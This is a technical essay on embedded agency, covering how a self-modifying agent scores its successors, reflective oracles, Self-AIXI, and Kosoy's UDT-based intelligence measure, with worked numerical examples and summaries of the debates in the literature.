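V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ].

Here πₜ is the contents of the agent's part of the environment on turn t, and the sum runs over all possible contents. ρ is the probability that πₜ follows the earlier contents π₁ … πₜ₋₁. The function u assigns the sequence so far a utility between 0 and 1, γₜ is the weight of the turn, as before, and the V on the right is the value of the sequence with πₜ added. The formula has no separate term for the agent's decisions because ρ now computes those too.

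The best starting program is the π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among all programs of at most l bits. Without this limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long. In practice, l is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the first program, and later ones can be any size the environment allows.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of l cells, and one pattern inside the square is its "heart". The utility u is 1 on every turn the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart, so a good starting square must avoid them. Because u is part of the formula that scores the agent, the square does not need to contain a statement of this goal.

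After the first turn, the agent may drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. From then on, πₜ is only the part of the grid that the utility function u uses, which could be the whole grid. For a lineage of programs, whoever chooses u therefore also chooses what counts as a successor.

### A rewrite that pays only if the successor acts

Suppose that only two turns count, and that they count equally. A program that acts on both turns earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. It could instead spend the first turn on a rewrite, which earns nothing, and leave the second turn to a successor that earns 0.9 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The rewrite is then worth 0.9p, which is more than 0.8 only if p is above 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. (In Orseau and Ring's formulas the weights add up to 1, so each turn would count for one half. That halves both totals but leaves the threshold unchanged.)

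The agent can't look p up in a table, as it could the failure rate of a drill, because the successor has a decision to make on the second turn. Suppose the successor could spend that turn rewriting itself into a third program that earns 1 per turn. With n turns left, acting on all of them earns 0.9n. Rewriting first earns n − 1 if the third program then acts on every turn, so rewriting is better when n is greater than 10. On the last turn n is 1, so the successor should act. But if its evaluator wrongly uses n = 20, it will calculate 18 for acting and 19 for rewriting, and the successor will rewrite itself and earn nothing.

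So p depends on what the successor's evaluator will output. The first program has the evaluator's text, but it still has to work out what the evaluator will output in a situation that has not occurred yet. If the successor keeps the same evaluator, the first program has to predict its own evaluator.

An agent could skip this prediction by using the rule that Everitt and colleagues call ignorant, which assumes that the present program will go on choosing the actions. It would then credit the rewrite with 0 for the first turn and 0.4 for the second, and would reject it even if p were 1. An agent that simply trusts its successor does no better, because if it takes p to be 1 when p is 0.5, it gives up 0.8 for an expected 0.45. The realistic rule avoids both mistakes but requires the agent to estimate p.

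### Why the self-reference is forced

The same reasoning applies more generally. Take any evaluator that estimates the score of a program.

1. The evaluator works out the score from a description of the environment.
2. The environment contains this same evaluator, as part of the program that it is scoring.
3. The program's results depend on what the evaluator will output later, because a successor will use it to make decisions or because something else in the environment reads it and reacts.
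4. A correct description of the environment covers everything that the program's results depend on.

Therefore, a correct description of the environment must describe the evaluator that is using it. This is forced self-reference.

The second premise fails for an outside evaluator. To predict how A will do, the warehouse owner must describe the evaluators inside A, B and C, since they determine which program runs on which day. But the owner's scoring method is not part of A, so the description can leave it out unless A has a copy and acts on it.

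The third premise can fail for an inside evaluator. If the successor is a fixed timetable that never evaluates anything, and nobody else reads the code, the evaluator has no influence after the first choice. The agent can then describe the rest of the world without mentioning the evaluator. But such a successor cannot improve itself any further.

The fourth premise concerns correct descriptions, which an agent may not have. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of the whole. It could instead estimate p from experience. If 95 of the last 100 successors acted when they should have, it might set p at 0.95 and go ahead. That number is still a crude claim about the evaluator, and the agent will misjudge a new successor that faces a choice the earlier ones never had.

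An evaluator can contain an exact description of itself without contradiction, because Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can have access to its own text. But the evaluator may not have enough computing steps to run the program it describes on every relevant input. Suppose an evaluator may take a million steps, and its successor, with the same allowance, could receive either of two observations. Running the successor on both may take two million steps, so the evaluator needs a shortcut, such as a proof about how the successor will decide.

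A good self-description can also keep an agent from evaluating its options. *Embedded Agency* points out that we usually compute an action's expected utility by conditioning on the action, which involves dividing by its probability. If the agent's self-description shows that it will reject the rewrite, then accepting the rewrite has probability zero and its expected utility is undefined, even though the agent was supposed to compute that utility before deciding. Orseau and Ring's formula avoids this problem when we use it to compare starting programs, because we evaluate each program by what it does and never have to ask what utility it would get by doing something else.

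### An environment that penalizes one program

Orseau and Ring remark that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. "Asymptotically" means in the long run, when early losses no longer matter. They reason that for every agent, some environment gives it a reward of 0 on every turn and gives all other agents a reward of 1.

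To build such an environment, we store in it the text e of the program we want to penalize. On the first turn, the environment compares the agent's code with e, character by character, and records the result where the agent cannot reach it. After that, it gives a reward of 0 on every turn if the texts matched and 1 if they did not. Comparing two finite texts always halts, so the environment is computable.

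The permanent record is necessary because the agent can rewrite itself. If the environment repeated the comparison on every turn, the program could add a blank line to its code on the first turn and collect the full reward from the second turn on. It would lose only one turn's reward, which does not matter in the long run.

Take any agent proposed as the best in the long run. In the environment built for its text, it earns 0 on every turn, while a program that does nothing earns 1. The proposed agent never catches up, so it is not the best in every environment.

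An ordinary environment, which sees only actions, can also permanently deprive an agent of reward. It could give 0 forever after one particular first action and 1 forever after any other, and a second environment could do the reverse. Every agent does worse than some other agent in at least one of the two, so the claim that no agent is best everywhere doesn't depend on access to the code. Access lets an environment single out one program text. The ordinary environment penalizes every program that starts with the wrong action, but the environment built for e would give full reward to a copy of the program with one superfluous line, even though the copy acts in exactly the same way.

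The penalty hardly affects a weighted average such as Υ. An environment that singles out e has to contain e in some form, so its shortest description is about as long as that of e. If e needs 1,000 bits, the environment's weight is around 2^(−1000), up to a factor that depends on the reference machine. Orseau and Ring's result therefore rules out a program that does as well as any other in every environment, but not one with the best average.

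This environment seems unfair as a test, because the penalized program's score doesn't measure its abilities. By Kleene's theorem, the program can compare its own text with e and work out that it will earn nothing, but it can't change the record. Excluding every environment that reads code would go too far, though. For example, a trading partner might hand over goods only after checking that the agent's program will pay for them. A program that would keep the goods without paying does badly here, and few people would call that unfair.

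### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) uses a condition that separates these two cases. The paper studies extended environments, which can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what it *would* do in a hypothetical situation. Formally, an extended environment is a function μ(π, h) of the agent π and the history h. To count towards the paper's measure of self-reflection, an environment must respond in the same way to every program that computes the same agent. The environment built for e fails this condition because it treats e differently from the copy with a superfluous line. The trading partner can meet the condition by simulating what the agent would do after receiving the goods, instead of searching the code for particular lines.

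Like Υ, their measure Υ_ext weights environments by complexity, but it covers all computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs self-reflection to get a high average, because many rewards will look random to it unless it takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account.

Two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment always tie on Υ, but they can score differently on Υ_ext. Suppose one agent always takes action *a*, and another does the same except that it takes action *b* if its history shows that it has just taken *b*. That history never occurs, because the second agent always opens with *a*. But an extended environment can simulate an agent's response to that history and give a reward of 1 only if the response is *a*, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets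 0. Alexander and colleagues show that the two agents' Υ_ext scores differ for at least one choice of reference machine, which they pick so that this environment has nearly all the weight.

Another example, Tempting Button, shows how such rewards can mislead a learner. An agent goes from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms have a button. In those rooms, the agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. In the other rooms, its action makes no difference. The environment instead simulates what the agent would have done if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed it and gains 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and never pushing averages +0.5. But whenever the agent sees a button, pushing it brings an immediate reward and does no later harm.

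Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps in Tempting Button and in a library of 25 such environments. They also ran each library environment with the rewards reversed, so that an agent that ignores its surroundings scores 0.

| Algorithm | Tempting Button, reward per turn | Library score | Library score with reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
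| DQN | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from a change to the agents that Alexander and colleagues call a reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the actions recorded in its history. If not, the history must be a simulation, and the agent repeats one fixed action from then on. Such a mismatch never happens in real interaction, so the change makes no difference in ordinary environments. In extended environments, it simplifies the agent's hypothetical behaviour, which makes rewards that depend on that behaviour easier to learn.

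The library is weak evidence about self-reflection. The highest score, 0.76, went to a very simple agent that responds to each observation with the first action it has not yet been punished for taking after that observation. Its score dropped to 0.71 with the reality check. Alexander and colleagues attribute the agent's success to the simplicity of the environments in the library.

Ordinary learning can sometimes substitute for self-reflection. The library paper includes a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if a simulation of the agent takes that other box alone. An agent that always takes just the second box gets $1,000,000 per turn, and one that always takes both gets $1,000. The standard algorithms soon learned to take one box, with no knowledge of the simulation. In this problem, the reward follows the same action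 that the simulation predicted. In Tempting Button, however, the agent receives the penalty in rooms where its action has no effect, so it has no action of its own to connect the penalty to.

Extended environments also allow a short description of a world with other agents in it. In one example, the agent looks after a baby and receives a reward when the baby laughs. The environment computes the baby's behaviour by running a second copy of the agent, so its description does not have to include another program. Similarly, when a successor inherits its parent's evaluator, much of what the parent needs to predict depends on code that the parent already contains.

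Whether a test is fair still depends on what it is for. Alexander and colleagues call an environment that punishes the reality check "highly contrived" and expect such environments to get little weight in a proper average. Their library gives all 25 environments equal weight because complexity is hard to measure, so its scores depend heavily on which environments they included. The condition that programs for the same agent must get the same response also excludes useful tests of speed, such as a library environment that counts the computing steps an agent takes and rewards fast answers. Two programs that always give the same answers can differ in speed, and speed is part of performance for an agent that has only the computing power its environment provides.

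It makes sense to leave out environments that penalize one particular program text when we compare what programs can do, but we have to include them to predict how a program will fare where people inspect and alter code. Extended environments cover only part of that situation, because their simulations never change the real agent.

### Scoring from outside and choosing from inside

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that an embedded agent affects its environment just by computing, so working out the consequences of its actions involves a self-referential computation, but they claim that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". We calculate V(π₁) for every permitted starting program, given the computing resources that the environment provides, and select the program with the highest value. That program reasons about itself to whatever extent is best for its environment, if at all, so we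 don't have to decide in advance how it should.

This works as a definition because the evaluator that computes V is not part of any program it scores, but it is much less useful as a procedure. A limit of 1,000 bits allows more than 2^1000 starting programs, and no program can calculate V exactly if ρ is a mixture of all computable environments. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ for our universe. They also observe that the programmers who choose π₁ are part of the environment. If those programmers keep updating the agent's code, its score depends on their later decisions, so they would have to predict their own decisions to calculate it.

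Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, accept the formula but point out that an agent choosing its own next version has to use it too. Orseau and Ring said that the choice of π₁ represents the goal of people trying to build a general artificial intelligence. Fallenstein and Soares reply that, by a similar argument, it represents the goal of a self-improving agent deciding what to become. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximize expected utility. An agent that uses the embedded formula treats its future versions as just another part of the environment, and it has to convince itself that they will behave well.

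They work with a simplified model in which the agent makes one observation and takes one action. The action covers both what the agent does in the world and the state it leaves itself in. If action *a* leaves a policy π′ in charge of the next turn, its expected utility is

EU(a) = P(∗) · EU∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

P(∗) is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that we can no longer describe what follows as an observation and a response. EU∗ is the expected utility in that case. Otherwise the successor makes observation o′ with probability P(o′) and responds with action π′(o′), and EU′ is the expected utility of that response. The sum runs over all possible observations.

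In the two-turn example, suppose the successor breaks down with probability 0.05 and then earns nothing. Otherwise, it decides to act with probability q, and earns 0.9 if it does. The rewrite is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × q, which is more than 0.8 only if q is above about 0.94. The agent could learn the breakdown probability from hardware records, but it has to reason about π′ to find q.

The agent has to predict its own evaluator to value either option, rewriting its program or leaving it unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares treat a decision not to self-modify as an action like any other, and it too leaves some program to act on the next turn. When we valued staying unchanged at 0.4 + 0.4, we assumed that the same program would act on the second turn. If it does so with probability 0.9, staying unchanged is worth only 0.76, and the rewrite is better once p is above about 0.84.

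Fallenstein and Soares warn that the agent must reason about itself, or about something more powerful than itself, and that diagonal arguments like those of Gödel and Turing show limits on how far any formal system can do this. The agent may approve obviously bad rewrites if its rules for trusting a successor are too strong, or be unable to approve obviously good ones if the rules are too weak. They study the problem in an agent that departs from its default action only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.

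## Estimating the score from inside the world

An agent could also judge its successors by probabilities instead of proofs. In the two-turn example, the value of the rewrite depended on q, the probability that the successor decides to act. The agent might estimate q by weighing hypotheses against experience, but this gets difficult when the successor contains the same estimation procedure. Another difficulty is that the agent gets no experience of most of the programs it compares, because it will never run them.

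### A world that contains its own predictor

The usual ideal of prediction is Solomonoff induction, a method for guessing the next bit of an endless string. Its hypotheses are all the programs that output such a string, each with a starting weight of 2^(−length), like the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure. When a new bit arrives, the hypotheses that gave it a low probability lose weight. If one of the hypotheses is true, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the total error is limited. For example, if the true hypothesis has a starting weight of 2^(−100), the predictor incurs at most 100 bits of prediction loss, however long the string gets. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on results of this kind in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, and call the condition that the truth must be among the hypotheses the "grain-of-truth property".

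A diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor violates this condition in some computable world. Suppose P is a program that reads the string so far and always halts with a guess at the next bit. Let W be a world that runs P and outputs the opposite bit. P then gets every bit of W wrong. W is also computable, and its program is only about a line longer than P. A stronger predictor could get W right by running P and flipping its answer, but the same construction gives a world that the stronger predictor gets wrong.

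*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains that Solomonoff induction, though not computable, has the same problem at a higher level. To find the next bit of every hypothesis without getting stuck on programs that loop forever, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. The oracle does not cover machines that use a halting oracle themselves, such as a Solomonoff predictor. The predictor's hypotheses therefore include every computable world but no world that contains another Solomonoff predictor.

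W is built to be perverse, but a well-meaning successor causes the same difficulty. If the successor inherits its parent's predictor, predicting its behavior takes as much computing power as the parent has, and the parent's hypotheses leave the successor out. Adding it to them doesn't help. Meulemans and colleagues describe two agents, each with a list of policies that the other might follow. Each agent works out its best policy, which may not be on the other's list. Adding it there changes the other agent's beliefs and possibly its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. The lists have to be a fixed point, meaning that they already contain the best policies that agents would compute from them.

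### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein and colleagues first consider a device that reports the output of any machine, including machines that use the device, and gives an arbitrary answer about machines that loop forever. This fails because a machine can query the device about its own output and then output the opposite. The device always answers, so this machine always halts, and the device's answer about it is wrong.

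A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by dealing in probabilities. A query names a machine M, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may query the same oracle. The rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
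- In all other cases the oracle may answer at random, with some fixed probability of a yes.

If M is certain to halt with a 0 or a 1, the last rule applies only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p. If M may loop, the oracle has more freedom. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and loops otherwise. The oracle must answer yes for every threshold below 0.3 and no for every threshold above 0.5. Under the definition that Meulemans and colleagues use, it picks a single point between these thresholds at which to switch from yes to no, which amounts to dividing the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

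The machine M that caused the problem queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. By Kleene's recursion theorem, M can contain the description of itself that it needs for this query. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

1. If r is below 0.5, M outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5. The oracle must then always say yes, which makes r equal to 1, a contradiction.
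2. If r is above 0.5, M outputs 0 with a probability above 0.5. The oracle must then always say no, which makes r equal to 0, again a contradiction.
3. If r is 0.5, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5. Here the oracle is free to answer at random, so r can be 0.5.

The oracle therefore has to toss a fair coin. If M had queried the oracle with a threshold of 0.3, the same steps would give r = 0.7, and M would output 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

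Suppose the successor in the two-turn example is this machine, and an output of 1 means that it acts. The rewrite is worth making only if q is above about 0.94, so the parent asks the oracle whether the successor's probability of acting exceeds 0.94. Since q is 0.5, the oracle always answers no, and the parent correctly rejects the rewrite. The coin toss affects only questions whose threshold is exactly 0.5.

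Fallenstein and colleagues report that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all machines at once, and that their proof is closely related to the one showing that games have Nash equilibria. For example, in a game where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, no pair of fixed choices is stable, but it is stable for both players to toss their coins fairly.

They then use the oracle to build a predictor that can handle machines as powerful as itself. Given a machine M that may loop, they construct a machine N that never loops. N tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer about M at the threshold 0.5. On tails, it moves the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75, depending on that answer, and repeats the procedure, halving the interval each time. N outputs each bit at least as often as M does. The predictor picks such a machine at random, favouring short ones.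 With the probability that the machine would have produced the string so far, the predictor keeps it and outputs its next bit. Otherwise, it picks again.

This predictor is itself a machine with access to the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it. Its predictions converge in every world that such a machine can compute. One of these worlds always outputs whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability. There, the predicted probability settles at 0.5, which is correct but no better than guessing.

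No program can replace the oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle says yes to any query. An ordinary machine could then run that program on the query of whether the machine itself outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5, and output 0 if the result was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The machine's output involves no chance, so the oracle must answer this query correctly with certainty. But the machine then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, an acceptance test that tosses coins but runs on an ordinary computer does not escape diagonal arguments. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors.

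### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, plans by working out the best action for every future situation and assuming that it will take that action, instead of predicting its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an alternative, Self-AIXI, which keeps one weighted set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It values each action by the reward it expects if it takes that action now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest value, and this action becomes new evidence for the self-model.

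The agent estimates that each choice is at least as good as the behaviour its self-model predicted. The self-model then learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice improves on that. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's over time on the histories Self-AIXI produces. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

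Their proof makes two assumptions. First, the agent's actual policy must be among the policies in its self-model. Catt and colleagues leave finding interesting classes of policies with this property to future work. Second, the agent must be "sensible off-policy". This condition concerns the agent's shortfall in a situation, which is the best value it could achieve there minus the value its self-model predicts. The largest expected shortfall after any action must be at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the agent's own actions. 1 + α must be less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, meaning that each step counts γ times as much as the one before.

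Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives a counterexample suggested by another researcher. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but it isn't sure it would swim once in the water, because it could also choose to sink.

Suppose the home island gives a reward of 0.5 a day, the other island gives 1, drowning gives 0, and γ is 0.9. We scale values to lie between 0 and 1, so a value is 0.1 times today's reward plus 0.9 times tomorrow's value. The agent still receives 0.5 on the day it jumps. Its self-model predicts that it will stay put if it is on land and will swim with probability 0.4 if it is in the water. Staying is then worth 0.5 and jumping is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41, so the agent stays. In the water it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and drowning 0, but it never gets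 there and so never learns that it would swim. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, which is worth 0.95.

The shortfall is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on land and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the water. With γ = 0.9, the condition fails because it allows the shortfall in the water to be at most about 1.11 times the shortfall on land, or 0.5. It would hold only if the self-model gave swimming a probability above 0.5. But at that level jumping is worth more than 0.5 and the agent would jump anyway, so Wyeth's complaint is exactly right in this example.

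Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. This rules out a general guarantee, though it does not show that Self-AIXI fails under every reference machine.

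The missing class of policies is easier to supply. Wyeth explains that if the self-model covers every policy that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute, it includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth also tried to replace the disputed condition with a simpler one, requiring only that the agent give a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it will keep choosing by its present rule, but has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

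An agent that planned like AIXI would reach the other island, but planning has its own drawback. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly this time, because it never predicts its own future actions. A self-predicting agent can learn from its record that its actions go wrong there, so the doubt that keeps the islander at home is useful to the robot.

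### Predicting a universe with the agent in it

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues merge them. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe, represented by a program that outputs the agent's actions and observations in a single sequence. The agent's own action can then be evidence about how the environment will respond. For example, an agent playing against a copy of itself can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate. The preference for short programs favours such beliefs, because a universe that uses the same code twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

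Either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, can keep the agent's own universe among the hypotheses. The inductor is a weighted mixture of all universes that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. Each query tests whether the mixture gives a probability greater than p to the next bit being b after the history h. The oracle may answer at random only when that probability is exactly p.

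If a universe may loop, the new device leaves the looping cases out of the predictions, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them to outcomes arbitrarily. But the new device requires all agents to start with the same weights and each machine to fix a limit on its oracle queries before it outputs the next bit. This rules out exact planning over an unlimited future, though an agent can plan further ahead and more accurately as time goes on.

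Meulemans and colleagues prove that the new device exists, that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe it covers, and that these universes include some that contain their agents. If the planning horizon grows without limit and the errors shrink to zero, the agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts as well as possible given its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. This result does not require the condition that Self-AIXI needed.

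This guarantee is much weaker than it may seem, because they also prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies an equilibrium of this kind. If an agent wrongly believes that any departure from its routine would be a disaster, it never departs and so never finds out that it was wrong. Merging self and world can make this worse, because the agent may take its own departure from routine as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. An agent that never rewrites itself can thus predict everything that happens to it perfectly and still be badly wrong about every rewrite it turns down.

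### Why a program's installation is misleading evidence

Someone choosing a program for a robot needs a score for each candidate but will install only one. The obvious score is the expected utility given that the robot runs the program, which we get by averaging utility over the possible worlds where it does.

Suppose half of all warehouses are rich and half are poor. A rich warehouse has a utility of 0.8 when its robot runs program Y, and a poor one has 0.2. Running program X instead raises either utility by 0.1. Rich owners install Y nine times out of ten, and poor owners install X nine times out of ten. The obvious score for Y is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and for X it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Y scores about twice as high as X even though X is better in every warehouse, because finding Y in a robot is evidence that its owner is rich.

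We could instead imagine that a miracle writes the program into the robot, regardless of what the owner would have done. This correctly scores X (0.6) above Y (0.5). But suppose a supplier delivers goods in advance only if it predicts, from how the owner chooses programs, that the robot will pay for them. The miracle changes the program without changing the supplier's earlier prediction, so a program that keeps the goods and doesn't pay gets a high score. In reality, an owner who would install that program would never have received the goods.

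A good score should hold the owner's wealth fixed when we vary the program, but let the supplier's prediction change with the program.

### "What should I program into my robot?"

Vanessa Kosoy, posting as Squark, proposed a score of this kind in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*. In UDT, or updateless decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave each possible output. Kosoy recommends reading a program's score as the value of that program as an answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?". The programmer faces this question first, but a self-modifying agent faces it too when it writes its successor.

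Calculating the score requires probabilities for mathematical statements whose truth is settled but which nobody has worked out yet. Kosoy fixes a formal system F and a depth of analysis D, then tosses a fair coin for every sentence of F to make it true or false. If the result contains a contradiction of length D or less, he tosses all the coins again. P_D(s) is the probability that the sentence s is true when the tossing stops. Kosoy acknowledges that Benja Fallenstein had already proposed essentially the same method.

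There are eight ways to assign truth values to the three sentences A, "A implies B" and B. If the only contradiction short enough to count is the one in which the first two are true and B is false, seven ways remain. B is true in four of them, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 0.57. As D grows, every sentence that F proves eventually gets probability 1, and every sentence that F refutes eventually gets 0. A sentence longer than D keeps its probability of 1/2, since it cannot appear in any contradiction short enough to count.

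An expected value follows from the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1:

E_D(U) = Σ 2^(−k) · P_D("the k-th binary digit of U is 1").

If the analysis shows that the first digit of the utility U is 1 and the second is 0, and every later digit has probability 1/2 of being 1, the expected value is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

Kosoy values a choice by conditioning on the sentence that the decision procedure makes it. The analysis stops at the greatest depth at which that sentence still has a positive probability, to avoid conditioning on something with probability zero. Suppose F needs a contradiction of length 50,000 to rule out that a particular owner installs X, but a proof of length 200 shows that installing X would lead to a utility of 0.9. At a depth of 49,999, installing X still has a positive probability, and its utility has already been proved. The method requires the consequences of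 a choice to be easier to prove than whether the procedure makes it.

The other ingredient is a way to weight hypotheses about the universe. Kosoy starts from an initial model N, a first guess at how the robot and perhaps its surroundings work, because nobody can program a machine without any idea of how it works. N may be wrong, so a parameter t states roughly how long we expect it to hold. A hypothesis H has the weight

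2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

where L(H) is the length of H in bits and t(H) is how long H agrees with N. With t = 100, the second factor is about 0.01 for a hypothesis that departs from N after one step, 0.63 for one that agrees for 100 steps, and 1 for one that always agrees. Hypotheses that contradict N immediately have no weight.

One commenter worried about a very simple universe that counts 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on and happens to agree with N for one step. With t = 100, it loses a factor of about 100, which it could make up for by being seven bits shorter than a serious rival hypothesis. Kosoy replied that t has to be large enough to suppress hypotheses like this one. At t = 1,000,000, the counting universe would have to be about 20 bits shorter.

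The score of a program Q₀ combines these parts:

I(Q₀) = Σ w(H) · E_max[ U(H) | "the robot in H runs Q₀" ].

Here w(H) is the weight of H, scaled so that the weights add up to 1, U(H) is the utility of the history that H generates, and E_max is the expected value at the greatest usable depth. The weights do not depend on Q₀, so in the warehouse example, rich and poor warehouses keep their equal shares whichever program we score. X then gets 0.6 and Y gets 0.5, as long as short proofs establish the consequences. The supplier's prediction does vary with the program, because within each hypothesis the supplier works out the owner's choice. Assuming that the owner installs the program that doesn't pay therefore implies that the supplier predicted it and delivered nothing.

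Meulemans and colleagues, by contrast, argue that conditioning on an action is the natural rule for an agent inside its world. The two approaches agree about copies, because an assumption about what a program outputs applies to every copy of it. They can disagree about the warehouses, where the evidence comes from the owner's wealth, which no choice of program can change.

No program can compute Kosoy's score or Legg and Hutter's. Kosoy's also accounts for the time spent thinking, because the robot's computations take place within each hypothetical universe. For this reason, Kosoy sees no simple description of the best program like the one AIXI provides for the older measure. She conjectures that t has a critical value below which an agent could not trust its own mind enough to learn anything, and above which what it knows would help it learn more.

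### Doubts about convergence and trust

One commenter asked whether it is wise in general to stop the analysis just before it reveals the agent's choice. Kosoy could offer only simple examples where this gives the right answer. A longer dispute was about what happens to the probabilities as D grows. For the program that the robot really runs, the greatest usable depth is infinite, because nothing ever contradicts the statement that the robot runs that program. The score is then a limit, which may not exist.

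The commenter argued against convergence using the three-sentence example. Suppose F can neither prove nor refute B. However deep the analysis goes, there are always longer sentences A for which it has not yet taken into account the contradiction between A, "A implies B" and the falsehood of B. Each such A can raise the probability of B from 0.5 to about 0.57, so the commenter expected the probability to keep changing forever. Kosoy answered with a case in which B is a new symbol that appears in no axiom. Every consistent assignment with B true then has a mirror image with B false, so the probability stays near 1/2. Neither side had a proof for the general case. Kosoy added that convergence is not a problem if the utility function is computable, because F can then settle each of its digits.

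The commenter who had asked about stopping the analysis early also objected that the method leaves the problem of self-trust unsolved, and Kosoy agreed. The problem reappears in the choice of F. We use F to work out what a program will achieve, but the program may be unable to use all of F in its own reasoning, because F cannot prove its own soundness. A program that reasons with a weaker theory may miss actions that we can show are good using F. Choosing a stronger F improves our evaluation of programs but not the programs' evaluation of their successors.

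Kosoy hoped probabilities might help a little. She guessed that a sentence of the form "every number n has property P" would approach probability 1 if F could prove each case separately. If F is consistent, the statement that F never proves a contradiction is such a sentence. A commenter replied with Will Sawin's result that any convergent method that gives probability 1 to all true statements of this kind must give probability 0 to some true statements of a more complex kind.

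### A robot in an ideal world

Kosoy published a revised measure in March 2014. She had found no good way to set t, and under the old weights, the agent could too easily lose trust in its own mind. For example, N might describe the agent as a human brain, down to the level of particle physics. If the agent then discovers that it is a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules, N is wrong, and the agent loses its grounds for trusting any of its own reasoning.

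The new measure separates the universe in which the robot works as designed from the one in which its results count. In an ideal universe, the hardware always obeys N and nothing can damage it. The physical universe is a separate hypothesis, weighted only by its simplicity, and may contain imperfect copies of the robot or none at all. To score a program q, we assume that the ideal robot runs q and work out the expected utility of the physical universe:

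I(q) is the average of E[ U(physical universe) | "the ideal robot runs q" ] over ideal universes that obey N and over all physical universes.

No physical cause connects the ideal robot to the physical universe. The assumption about the robot matters only because it is logically related to what happens in the physical universe, where a similar process may have produced a similar program. The parameter t disappears, and an early violation of N in the physical universe no longer removes the agent's reason to trust itself. Kosoy also replaced the coin tosses for logical statements with a probability based on randomly chosen proofs.

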